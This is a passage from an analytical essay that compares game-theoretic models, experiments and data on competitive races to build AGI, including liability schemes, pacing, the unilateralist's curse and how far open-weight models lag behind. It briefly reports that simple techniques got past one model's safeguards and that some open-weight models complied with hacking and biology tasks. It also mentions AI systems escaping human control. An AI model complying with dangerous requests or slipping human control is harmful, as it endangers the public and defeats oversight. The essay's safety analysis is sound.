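Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. It might convince states that D, the cost of a catastrophe, is larger than they thought, but D cancels out. The model does not support so strong a conclusion, because a system that fails also wins no prize, so the probability of a catastrophe does not cancel out. If an accident convinced both states that their systems had a 10 percent chance of working instead of 50 percent, the threshold for deploying would rise from 2 to 10. Developers would probably learn more from a real accident about how easily their systems fail than about how bad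 the worst failure could be.

### Liability and a shared prize

Both of Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Under the first, anyone who wants to deploy AGI must first deposit money with an independent custodian, and forfeits it by deploying without a safety certificate. Only the leader can lose this money, so this liability does not cancel out. Tan calculates that it must be 2D, because each of the two states loses D in a catastrophe and the leader would otherwise ignore the other's loss. In the example, a liability of 20 raises the threshold for deploying from 2 to 22.

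Tan admits that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still raise the threshold, and Tan thinks they suit severe disasters that people would survive. In the calculation, the leader loses its deposit only if its system fails, but the proposed scheme would take the deposit from anyone who deploys without a certificate, even if the system works. A certain loss deters more than a possible one, so a deposit of 10 would be enough in the example. Halving the deposit in this way helps with survivable disasters, but the amount needed to deter a risk of global ruin would still be more than anyone could deposit.

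The second remedy is to share the prize, as in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 5/11 of the value, about 45 percent, raises the threshold to 22, the same as full liability does. The required share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. At one half, nobody wants to lead, because the leader alone bears the cost of deployment. The states would have to agree on the split before either knew who would win, and the winner would then have to give up nearly half of the technology's value.

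Tan argues that inspections help only for part of the race. A leader that can verify its rival is years behind has time for safety work. But near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

### Why restraint might be stable after all

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025), reaches a more hopeful result. In its game, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI, and that country receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. The countries are equally likely to win if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates wins with a probability x of less than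 one half. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 20 percent for x, a country can expect these payoffs:

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 1 |

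When the danger lowers payoffs by 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, as Han and colleagues' players do: both accelerate and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. If the reduction, c, is 5 instead, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. This is true whenever c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2.4 here.

Abraham and colleagues summarise this condition as the risk outweighing the first-mover advantage, which makes it sound harder to meet than it is. In the example, the whole advantage of winning is 8, but a danger of 2.4 is enough. Accelerating only raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, so it gains 30 percent of that advantage.

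Restraint is never the only stable outcome, though. The last two rows of the table show the payoffs to a country whose rival is accelerating. Both fall by 4 when the danger rises from 1 to 5, so accelerating is still better by 2.4, as it would be at any level of danger. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. In both models, then, a country whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too. The models differ on whether the country can expect its rival to hold back.

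Tan replies that the RAND game describes the period before a race, whereas the race to AGI has already begun and each side must assume the other will accelerate. This is an empirical claim that the mathematics cannot settle. A race that lasts for years gives both sides many chances to change course.

The cancellation in the RAND game also depends on assuming that a second accelerating country adds no danger beyond what the first creates, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If the second country's acceleration added more than 2.4 to the cost in the example, that country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. An increase that large seems quite plausible to me for AGI only if two hurried projects are likely to fail in separate ways.

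In a second version of the game, the countries choose repeatedly whether to hold back or accelerate, and AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Progress short of AGI also brings some benefit. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is probably far off, because a country that abandons it has more to lose before the race ends. If AGI is distant enough, each country can deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, provided that joint restraint benefits them more in the meantime than joint acceleration. Even this condition may not hold, because AI companies earn money from each new model. The threat also works only if a country can find out that its rival has accelerated.

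### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that, like competitors in a real race, can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable system stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means advancing capability only as fast as safety knowledge advances.

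The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with the profits from going faster. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it develops at top speed and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival develops at top speed, while safety advances at half of top speed. For simplicity, assume the hazard is constant beyond the threshold.

- With a hazard below 0.5, the firms race. Racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing together by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which more than makes up for the danger.
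- With a hazard between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to pace against a rival that always races.
- With a hazard above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. A leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and escapes a hazard greater than that until its rival catches up.

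A greater danger therefore does deter these firms. The danger depends only on the more capable of the two systems, so a firm that is ahead can lower it by slowing down, even if its rival keeps going. Tan's states cannot lower the danger this way, because one of them will deploy regardless of what the other does.

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen once its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows down but the rival never does. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing, a loss of about 1.5 percent. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the same slowdown by the leader leads to permanent safety. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit will not accept it without getting something in return.

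Faster safety research, more patient firms and an early start also favour pacing. When capability is already far beyond the threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the firms prefer to keep racing, and the systems they have already built would remain dangerous throughout any pause. Two firms that would have paced from the beginning may therefore refuse to start pacing later.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

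So far each firm has been able to see how capable the other's systems are. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version that allows for internal use, in which a firm deploys each system after a fixed lag and its rival cannot see the system until then. Profit and danger also begin at deployment. A firm that agreed to pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot remove.

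In the middle range of hazard, pacing can therefore be sustained only if the lag is short enough. With the growth rates used above and a discount rate of 3, as in the paper's examples, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.2 units of time at a hazard of 0.7 and 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9. The units do not correspond to any number of months, but a somewhat greater hazard makes the tolerable lag about three times as long. Above a hazard of 1, pacing can be sustained at any lag, although joint racing also remains an equilibrium.

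Firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A company that does this gives up some secrecy but gives its rivals less reason to suspect it of racing.

Careful developers can race to disaster if they suspect strongly enough that a rival is a rogue actor, even when it isn't. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that cannot resume once they stop. Each thinks the other might be a type that never stops, which closely resembles a rogue actor. The paper considers a situation so dangerous that each firm would rather stop at once if its rival did. When trust is low, every equilibrium still ends in disaster, even if both firms are sensible. With moderate trust, the firms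 may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring does not always help these firms. If a firm can quickly learn that its rival has stopped, it can wait for confirmation before stopping and earn a little more in the meantime. When both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it once detection is very fast. Inspections that take months could conceivably be worse than none, while continuous monitoring would still be worthwhile.

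### What the disagreement is about

The models give different answers partly because they make a catastrophe "larger" in different ways. Tan and the RAND researchers increase its severity, while Fudenberg and Koh increase its probability. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm loses all its future profits in any disaster, so one that bankrupts two companies is as bad for the firm as one that kills everybody. They note that firms which also cared about the losses of others would pace more readily. Their result therefore does not refute Tan's claim about severity, and Tan's formula leaves some room for probability to matter.

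The more important difference is in what happens when one competitor holds back. Tan assumes that the other deploys at once, with the same chance of failure. In the RAND game the other may hold back too, and in Fudenberg and Koh's it can see the restraint and respond to it. Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race, when a developer knows that its rival has a finished system and means to use it, but fits poorly when the next milestone is a year away and each side can watch the other. Fear of catastrophe is therefore more likely to restrain competitors early in a race and when they can observe each other, though it will not restrain an actor that does not believe in the danger.

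### Waiting in order to learn

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model published by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in 2022, states have another reason to wait, because they learn how to make the technology safer over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version that it understands poorly, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up.

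A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or very far behind, waits. A hostile laggard that is close behind is more dangerous, because it would probably lose with a safe version and might win with a risky one. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner just far enough behind to need a shortcut. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those at the back have given up. In this situation, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. The leader may also deploy early to stop the laggard from deploying a risky version, which is the saviour's motive in Tan's model.

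*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes a risk compensation effect, in which making a technology safer can increase the overall danger because states are no longer deterred from deploying it. For example, a state might refuse to deploy a system with a 20 percent chance of disaster but accept one with a 10 percent chance. Research that lowers the system's risk from 20 to 10 percent then raises the actual chance of disaster from zero to 10 percent. Further research lowers it again. The effect is smaller between bitter enemies, who would have deployed the more dangerous version anyway.

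A leader might also offer a laggard something in return for waiting. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides gain from keeping it. When the rewards of leadership are high, the size of the gap between the rivals determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

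### How much a common rule would slow the race

Unlike these models, Gan's three-lab scenario, described earlier, gives a length of time in months. It covers a period of rapid progress called the takeoff. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable, while 5 percent always goes to safety.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
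|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs decide separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for all labs together | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may delay takeoff by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

Danger only weakly restrains the labs in this model. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the total over the whole takeoff) by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the month only if the reduction is at least 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of this 0.083, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates for all three, and the remaining 0.075 because a lab that waits is less likely to win the prize.

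The contest is the main cause of danger only if takeoff is very dangerous to begin with. The other cause is that labs don't count all the danger they create. The two causes multiply each other, so the contest's share depends on which one Gan removes first. When the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, removing the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the labs first have to count all the danger they create, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards supplies only 39 percent of the reduction. The average over both orders is 65 percent. When the probability starts at 25 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, with an average of 44 percent.

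If one lab cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Rules for auditing safety without limiting speed, like the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, do not change each lab's reasons for hurrying.

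Publishing all capability findings immediately works better than only removing the contest, and it slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. Each lab's research then advances all three labs, so each lab has to account for all the danger its research adds. The calculation covers only the three labs, but published findings would also help groups that have no interest in slowing down.

Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The judgement that strict safety rules would lower the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent comes from the same scenario, and Gan uses it to calculate how quickly safety research reduces that probability. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that racing labs use half of it for capability research, and that the prize makes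 up half of what the labs stand to gain.

The calibration fails when some of these inputs change. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the pace that Gan assumed. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so a lab can reduce its exposure by getting through them quickly. Its best choice is either to stop almost completely or to go as fast as it can. With the contest at its original strength, the labs go as fast as they can.

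The calibration also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the neglect of other labs' losses would then push the labs beyond the assumed pace even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI were 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not rule out Gan's scenario, because they are not for a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. But someone who thinks the risk is that low even at full speed should expect the labs to hurry with or without a prize.

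## How the least cautious developer can decide for everyone

Real developers disagree about how dangerous a system is, unlike those in most of these models. This disagreement can lead to an unsafe deployment even if nobody cares about winning. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that if any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the actor with the most favourable opinion of the step decides for all of them.

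### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

In the model, N actors each consider the same step, such as deploying an AI system. The step has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows this value. Each actor makes an estimate with a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each actor has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the probability that at least one does so is

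P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to deploy. The chance that five developers all refrain is 0.95^5, or 77 percent, so the chance that at least one deploys is 23 percent. With twenty developers, it is 64 percent. To reduce that to 5 percent, each of the twenty would have to make this mistake only about once in 390 decisions.

An error rate of 5 percent corresponds to a fairly clear case, with the true value about 1.6 standard deviations of the error below zero. At one standard deviation below zero, each developer errs 16 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five deploys is 58 percent. The risk also accumulates as new systems arrive. If five developers make fresh judgments about three harmful systems in a row, each with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong deployment is 54 percent.

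Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor wants what is best for everyone. In a race, the first to deploy also wins a prize, which may make developers more optimistic. If the prize raises every developer's estimate by half a standard deviation, each developer's chance of wrongly deploying rises from 5 to about 13 percent, and the chance that at least one of five wrongly deploys rises from 23 to 49 percent.

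### Shared mistakes and unequal developers

The formula treats the developers' errors as independent, but real developers read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose half the time they all reach the same verdict, which is wrong 5 percent of the time, and otherwise they judge independently.

| How the developers judge | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 23% | 64% |
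| Half the time with one shared verdict | 14% | 35% |
| Always with one shared verdict | 5% | 5% |

Shared judgment makes a wrong deployment less likely, but when one happens, more developers make the same mistake. In every row of the table, twenty developers make one wrong deployment on average. Shared judgment therefore helps if a single unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe, but helps much less if the harm grows with the number of unsafe systems.

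Differences in caution matter more. Suppose four developers each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly deploying and a fifth has a 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one wrongly deploys is 33 percent. If the four careful developers became perfect, it would fall only to 30 percent. If the fifth became as careful as the others, it would fall to 5 percent, and if the fifth could not build the system at all, it would fall to 4 percent. When developers are this unequal, the careful ones can do little to reduce the total risk by improving their own judgment, and a lot depends on when the careless one becomes able to build the system.

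### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": actors in this situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They could share their evidence, though people often still disagree after doing so. They could also each assume that their own estimate is the highest in the group and discount it. In one example, four actors who cannot communicate should act only if the step looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing. If the step is actually one standard deviation worse, this rule reduces the chance that any of them acts from 50 percent to 9 percent.

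A simpler remedy is to hold a vote and obey it. If five developers each err independently 5 percent of the time, a majority errs only 0.1 percent of the time. If all five instead share a single verdict half the time, and that verdict is also wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority's error rate rises to 2.6 percent, because voting cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because any developer could block a beneficial system. If each wrongly and independently objected 5 percent of the time, the group would block 23 percent of beneficial systems.

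The vote works only if everyone obeys it. If the careless developer with a 30 percent chance of deploying ignores the result, the risk is still at least 30 percent. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which four nations agree to vote on a project to cool the climate and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless. They suggest that it might be fair to deny the fifth nation a vote, but that would not stop it. He Jiankui similarly edited the genes of babies despite a scientific consensus against doing so.

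It is also unclear who should vote. Some developers may have stopped building AGI because they thought it was too dangerous. A vote among those still able to deploy it would exclude them and favour the optimists. It would also exclude nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm.

Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that people acting alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends this view. The case for deference is stronger for deploying AGI than for leaking documents, because the world can usually recover from a delay but might not recover from a catastrophe. However, an employee who warns the public about a reckless deployment also acts alone, and a general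 habit of deferring to colleagues would discourage such warnings.

### How many actors could deploy a dangerous system

Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and Naudé and Dimitri's estimate of about half a dozen serious competitors is still plausible. Far more can run a model that someone else has trained. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. The number of potential deployers then depends on how long such open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

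*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

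The lag seems longer for hacking, one of the more dangerous capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and another Chinese model. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

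These figures come from different tests of different models, so the real difference between hacking and general capability may be smaller than it looks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks. None of these tests measures the lag for AGI. A developer might also decide that a system is too valuable or too dangerous to publish.

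Open-weight models lag further behind in safeguards than in capability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model AISI tested, occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied if the testers tried again.

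A dispute over GLM-5.3 closely resembles the situation Bostrom and colleagues modelled. In spring 2026, Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated hacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Within about five months, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of free software should have strong defensive tools too. It also set up a programme to give selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai,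 but AISI's results for earlier open-weight models point the same way. Both companies justified their decisions by the public benefit, and the more optimistic company's decision determined what attackers could get.

### Stolen models and computing power

A rogue actor could steal a leading model instead of waiting for open-weight models to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects against the best-resourced states. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A thief would still need enough skill to run and improve the model.

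Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers (distillation). A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that such copies do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Distillation requires access to the original model, so a system is harder to distill if its developer keeps it entirely internal.

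Most people can afford the computing power to use AI on a small scale. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for older closed models. But running thousands of copies of an AGI at once requires many chips, so computing power limits what a small group can do with a stolen AGI much more than it limits who can run one.

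### What a short lag means for careful developers

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models. A careful developer can also use the time to make its own system safer. Suppose it finishes a dangerous system in January and needs eight months to make it safe. If a careless developer is six months behind, it can deploy a similar system in July, two months before the careful developer is done. The remaining work still makes the careful developer's own system safer, but a dangerous system may already be in use. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a similar view of restricting a single hacking model.

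Careful developers probably have somewhat more time than the published figures imply. Raschka measured the lag from the day a closed model became public, but its developer may have had a system that strong for months by then and used the time for internal testing. If AI research speeds up, a three-month lag will also cover more progress, so followers could be as many months behind as they are now but have much weaker systems than the leaders.

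### The argument for racing a careless rival

If a careless developer will soon be able to deploy AGI anyway, a careful one might conclude that it must get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a version of this argument for states. For a developer, it needs five premises:

1. Developers will soon be able to build AGI.
2. Whoever controls AGI first can stop others from deploying dangerous systems.
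3. A careless developer is much more likely than a careful one to cause a disaster or misuse its power.
4. The careless developer will keep racing whatever the careful one does.
5. The careful developer will still be safer than its rival if it races.

The premises have serious support. AGI could do the work of very many skilled people, and economic and technological superiority could turn into military superiority. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the most capable models, which suggests that a careful developer that stopped would not delay the technology for long. A developer that stays at the front may also help safety research, since its researchers can study the most capable systems and use them as assistants. And if AGI can cure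 diseases, more people will die of those diseases with every year of delay.

Some invented numbers show when racing would help. Suppose the careless developer's system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful developer's has a 10 percent chance if it takes its time and 30 percent if it races. Racing raises its chance of finishing first from 20 to 60 percent. If only the first system matters, the risk of catastrophe is

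- 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38% if the careful developer races, and
- 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42% if it takes its time.

Racing reduces the risk by 4 percentage points, even though it triples the danger of the careful developer's own system. This is a respectable argument for racing, and it does not depend on greed or a wish to dominate. But the benefit disappears if racing raises the chance of catastrophe from the careful developer's system to 37 percent instead of the expected 30. Premise 5 is therefore too weak, because a developer can be clearly safer than its rival and still make the world less safe by racing.

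### Would arriving first stop the rival?

The calculation also assumes that the developer that finishes second never deploys its system. If both developers eventually deploy and the two systems fail independently, the risk is 65 percent when the careful developer races and 55 percent when it takes its time. Finishing first no longer helps, so racing only makes the careful developer's own system more dangerous.

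Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would give a state enough power to stop others. They think it might need to be many generations of AI ahead of its rivals. Rivals could steal the leader's model, sabotage its project or attack its data centres before its lead grew that large. The measured lags give their doubts some support, since a leader whose rivals are only months behind has little time to use its advantage.

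Defenders of racing can reply that self-improving AI systems could turn a three-month lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the system, in which case no developer or state would have the advantage. The defenders' reply could still hold, but only if progress were fast enough to leave rivals far behind and slow enough for the winner to keep control.

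### Would the winner be safe?

A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next replaces it. This partly answers the claim that safety research needs advanced systems, because researchers get those systems sooner but understand less about each one when the next arrives. Tests for dangerous capabilities also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when the results are bad.

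Defenders can object that one careful developer does not set the pace of the whole field, and that slowing down may only give its researchers weaker systems to study. This objection is strongest for a developer with several close rivals and weaker for a leader, whose progress is part of the reason others hurry to catch up.

Making AGI obey its developers would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war by a frightened rival, a series of disruptions that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. A race could also make nuclear war more likely, for example if AI could locate nuclear-armed submarines, which might tempt a state to strike first. Laws and treaties could reduce these dangers, but legislators and diplomats cannot speed up their work to match the pace of AI.

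### Will the rival race whatever happens?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoffs to show how their objections change a state's choice. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | As supporters of racing see it | With the added dangers | With doubts about the winner's advantage too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
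| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the final column, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. They therefore conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a cautious state could reasonably race just in case. It would no longer be better if a race between both states were worse than letting the rival win. They mention this possibility, since human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, but do not include it in the table.

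Their better argument is that a state that races gives its rivals a reason to race too, and may convince them that restraint is impossible. In the earlier example, suppose the careless developer feels less hurried when the careful one takes its time, and the danger of the careless developer's system falls from 50 to 40 percent. The overall risk is then 34 percent if the careful developer takes its time, compared with 38 percent if it races. If the danger fell only to 45 percent, the two choices would carry equal risk.

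The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that states were not in a race to AGI, pointing to modest government spending, the movement of researchers between countries and the publication of leading models. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet seem intent on racing to AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, the United States could prompt China to race by racing itself.

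Companies have fewer alternatives to competing than states do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want states to agree on safety rules, verify that others follow them and punish violations, perhaps with severe economic sanctions. They point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. A company can lobby for such rules, but it cannot impose sanctions or inspect a competitor. If its government will not act, the company therefore has a better excuse for competing than the government does.

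That excuse justifies only some of what a company might do to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI faster than others. A company can instead try to stay near the front while delaying deployment whenever test results warrant it. If Karnofsky is right that good precautions can require little sacrifice, the company would lose little by doing this. The argument for competing is much weaker once staying ahead requires the company to give up the precautions that made it preferable to its rivals.

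### Denying dangerous AI to rogue actors

Governments could instead try to reduce the number of actors able to deploy dangerous systems. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes treating advanced AI like the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips from sale to disposal and could require features that reveal a chip's location. Developers would guard their models' weights against hackers and disloyal employees. AI companies would screen requests for signs of malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous pathogens.

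At the error rate used earlier, if these measures kept the number of capable actors at five instead of twenty, the chance of at least one wrong deployment would be 23 percent instead of 64 percent. The benefit would be larger if the excluded actors were the most reckless. But guarding weights doesn't help when a developer chooses to publish its model, and tracking large stocks of chips will not stop a small group from running such a model. The proposal also targets only terrorists and small pariah states, so it would leave a hasty company or a major power in the race.

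Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain major powers. A state that tried to dominate others with AI could expect them to disrupt its project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deterrent could gain time but would probably not last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If projects became very hard to hack, the only option left would be military attack, which risks nuclear escalation.

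The two parts of the strategy also conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting rival states watch and sabotage the project. Its preferred alternative is an enforceable international agreement under which all states could halt dangerous AI development together.

Any one of several states can carry out sabotage alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies to it too. If five states each had a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless AI project for an attempt at domination, the chance that at least one of them attacked it would be 23 percent.

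## Experiments and war games about AI races

The models described so far rely on assumptions about how competitors make decisions. Experiments and war games put people in the competitors' place and record what they do. The players are mostly online volunteers, students and policy experts who risk a few pounds at most. Their behaviour is therefore only a rough guide to what the head of an AI company would do.

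### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to play a race between two companies. They publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data, and the predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but people chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both cases. They also expected people who generally accept more risk to choose unsafe development more often, but found no link when they measured this attitude with a choice among six gambles.

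The game is a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled. In each round, two strangers choose safe or unsafe development without knowing each other's choice. Safe development moves a player's company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Each player also earns 1 point per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If their choices differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average and the players don't know when it will end.

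The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who are level split the prize. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who was unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser never suffers a setback, so they keep their points from the rounds.

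The rules imply these expected payoffs, in points, for some simple ways of playing a nine-round race:

| Own play | Rival's play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

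A single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that is always safe, and it is almost as rewarding at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60. The higher maximum mainly hurts players who are unsafe nearly all the time, which may partly explain why raising it made no difference.

### How players reacted to each other

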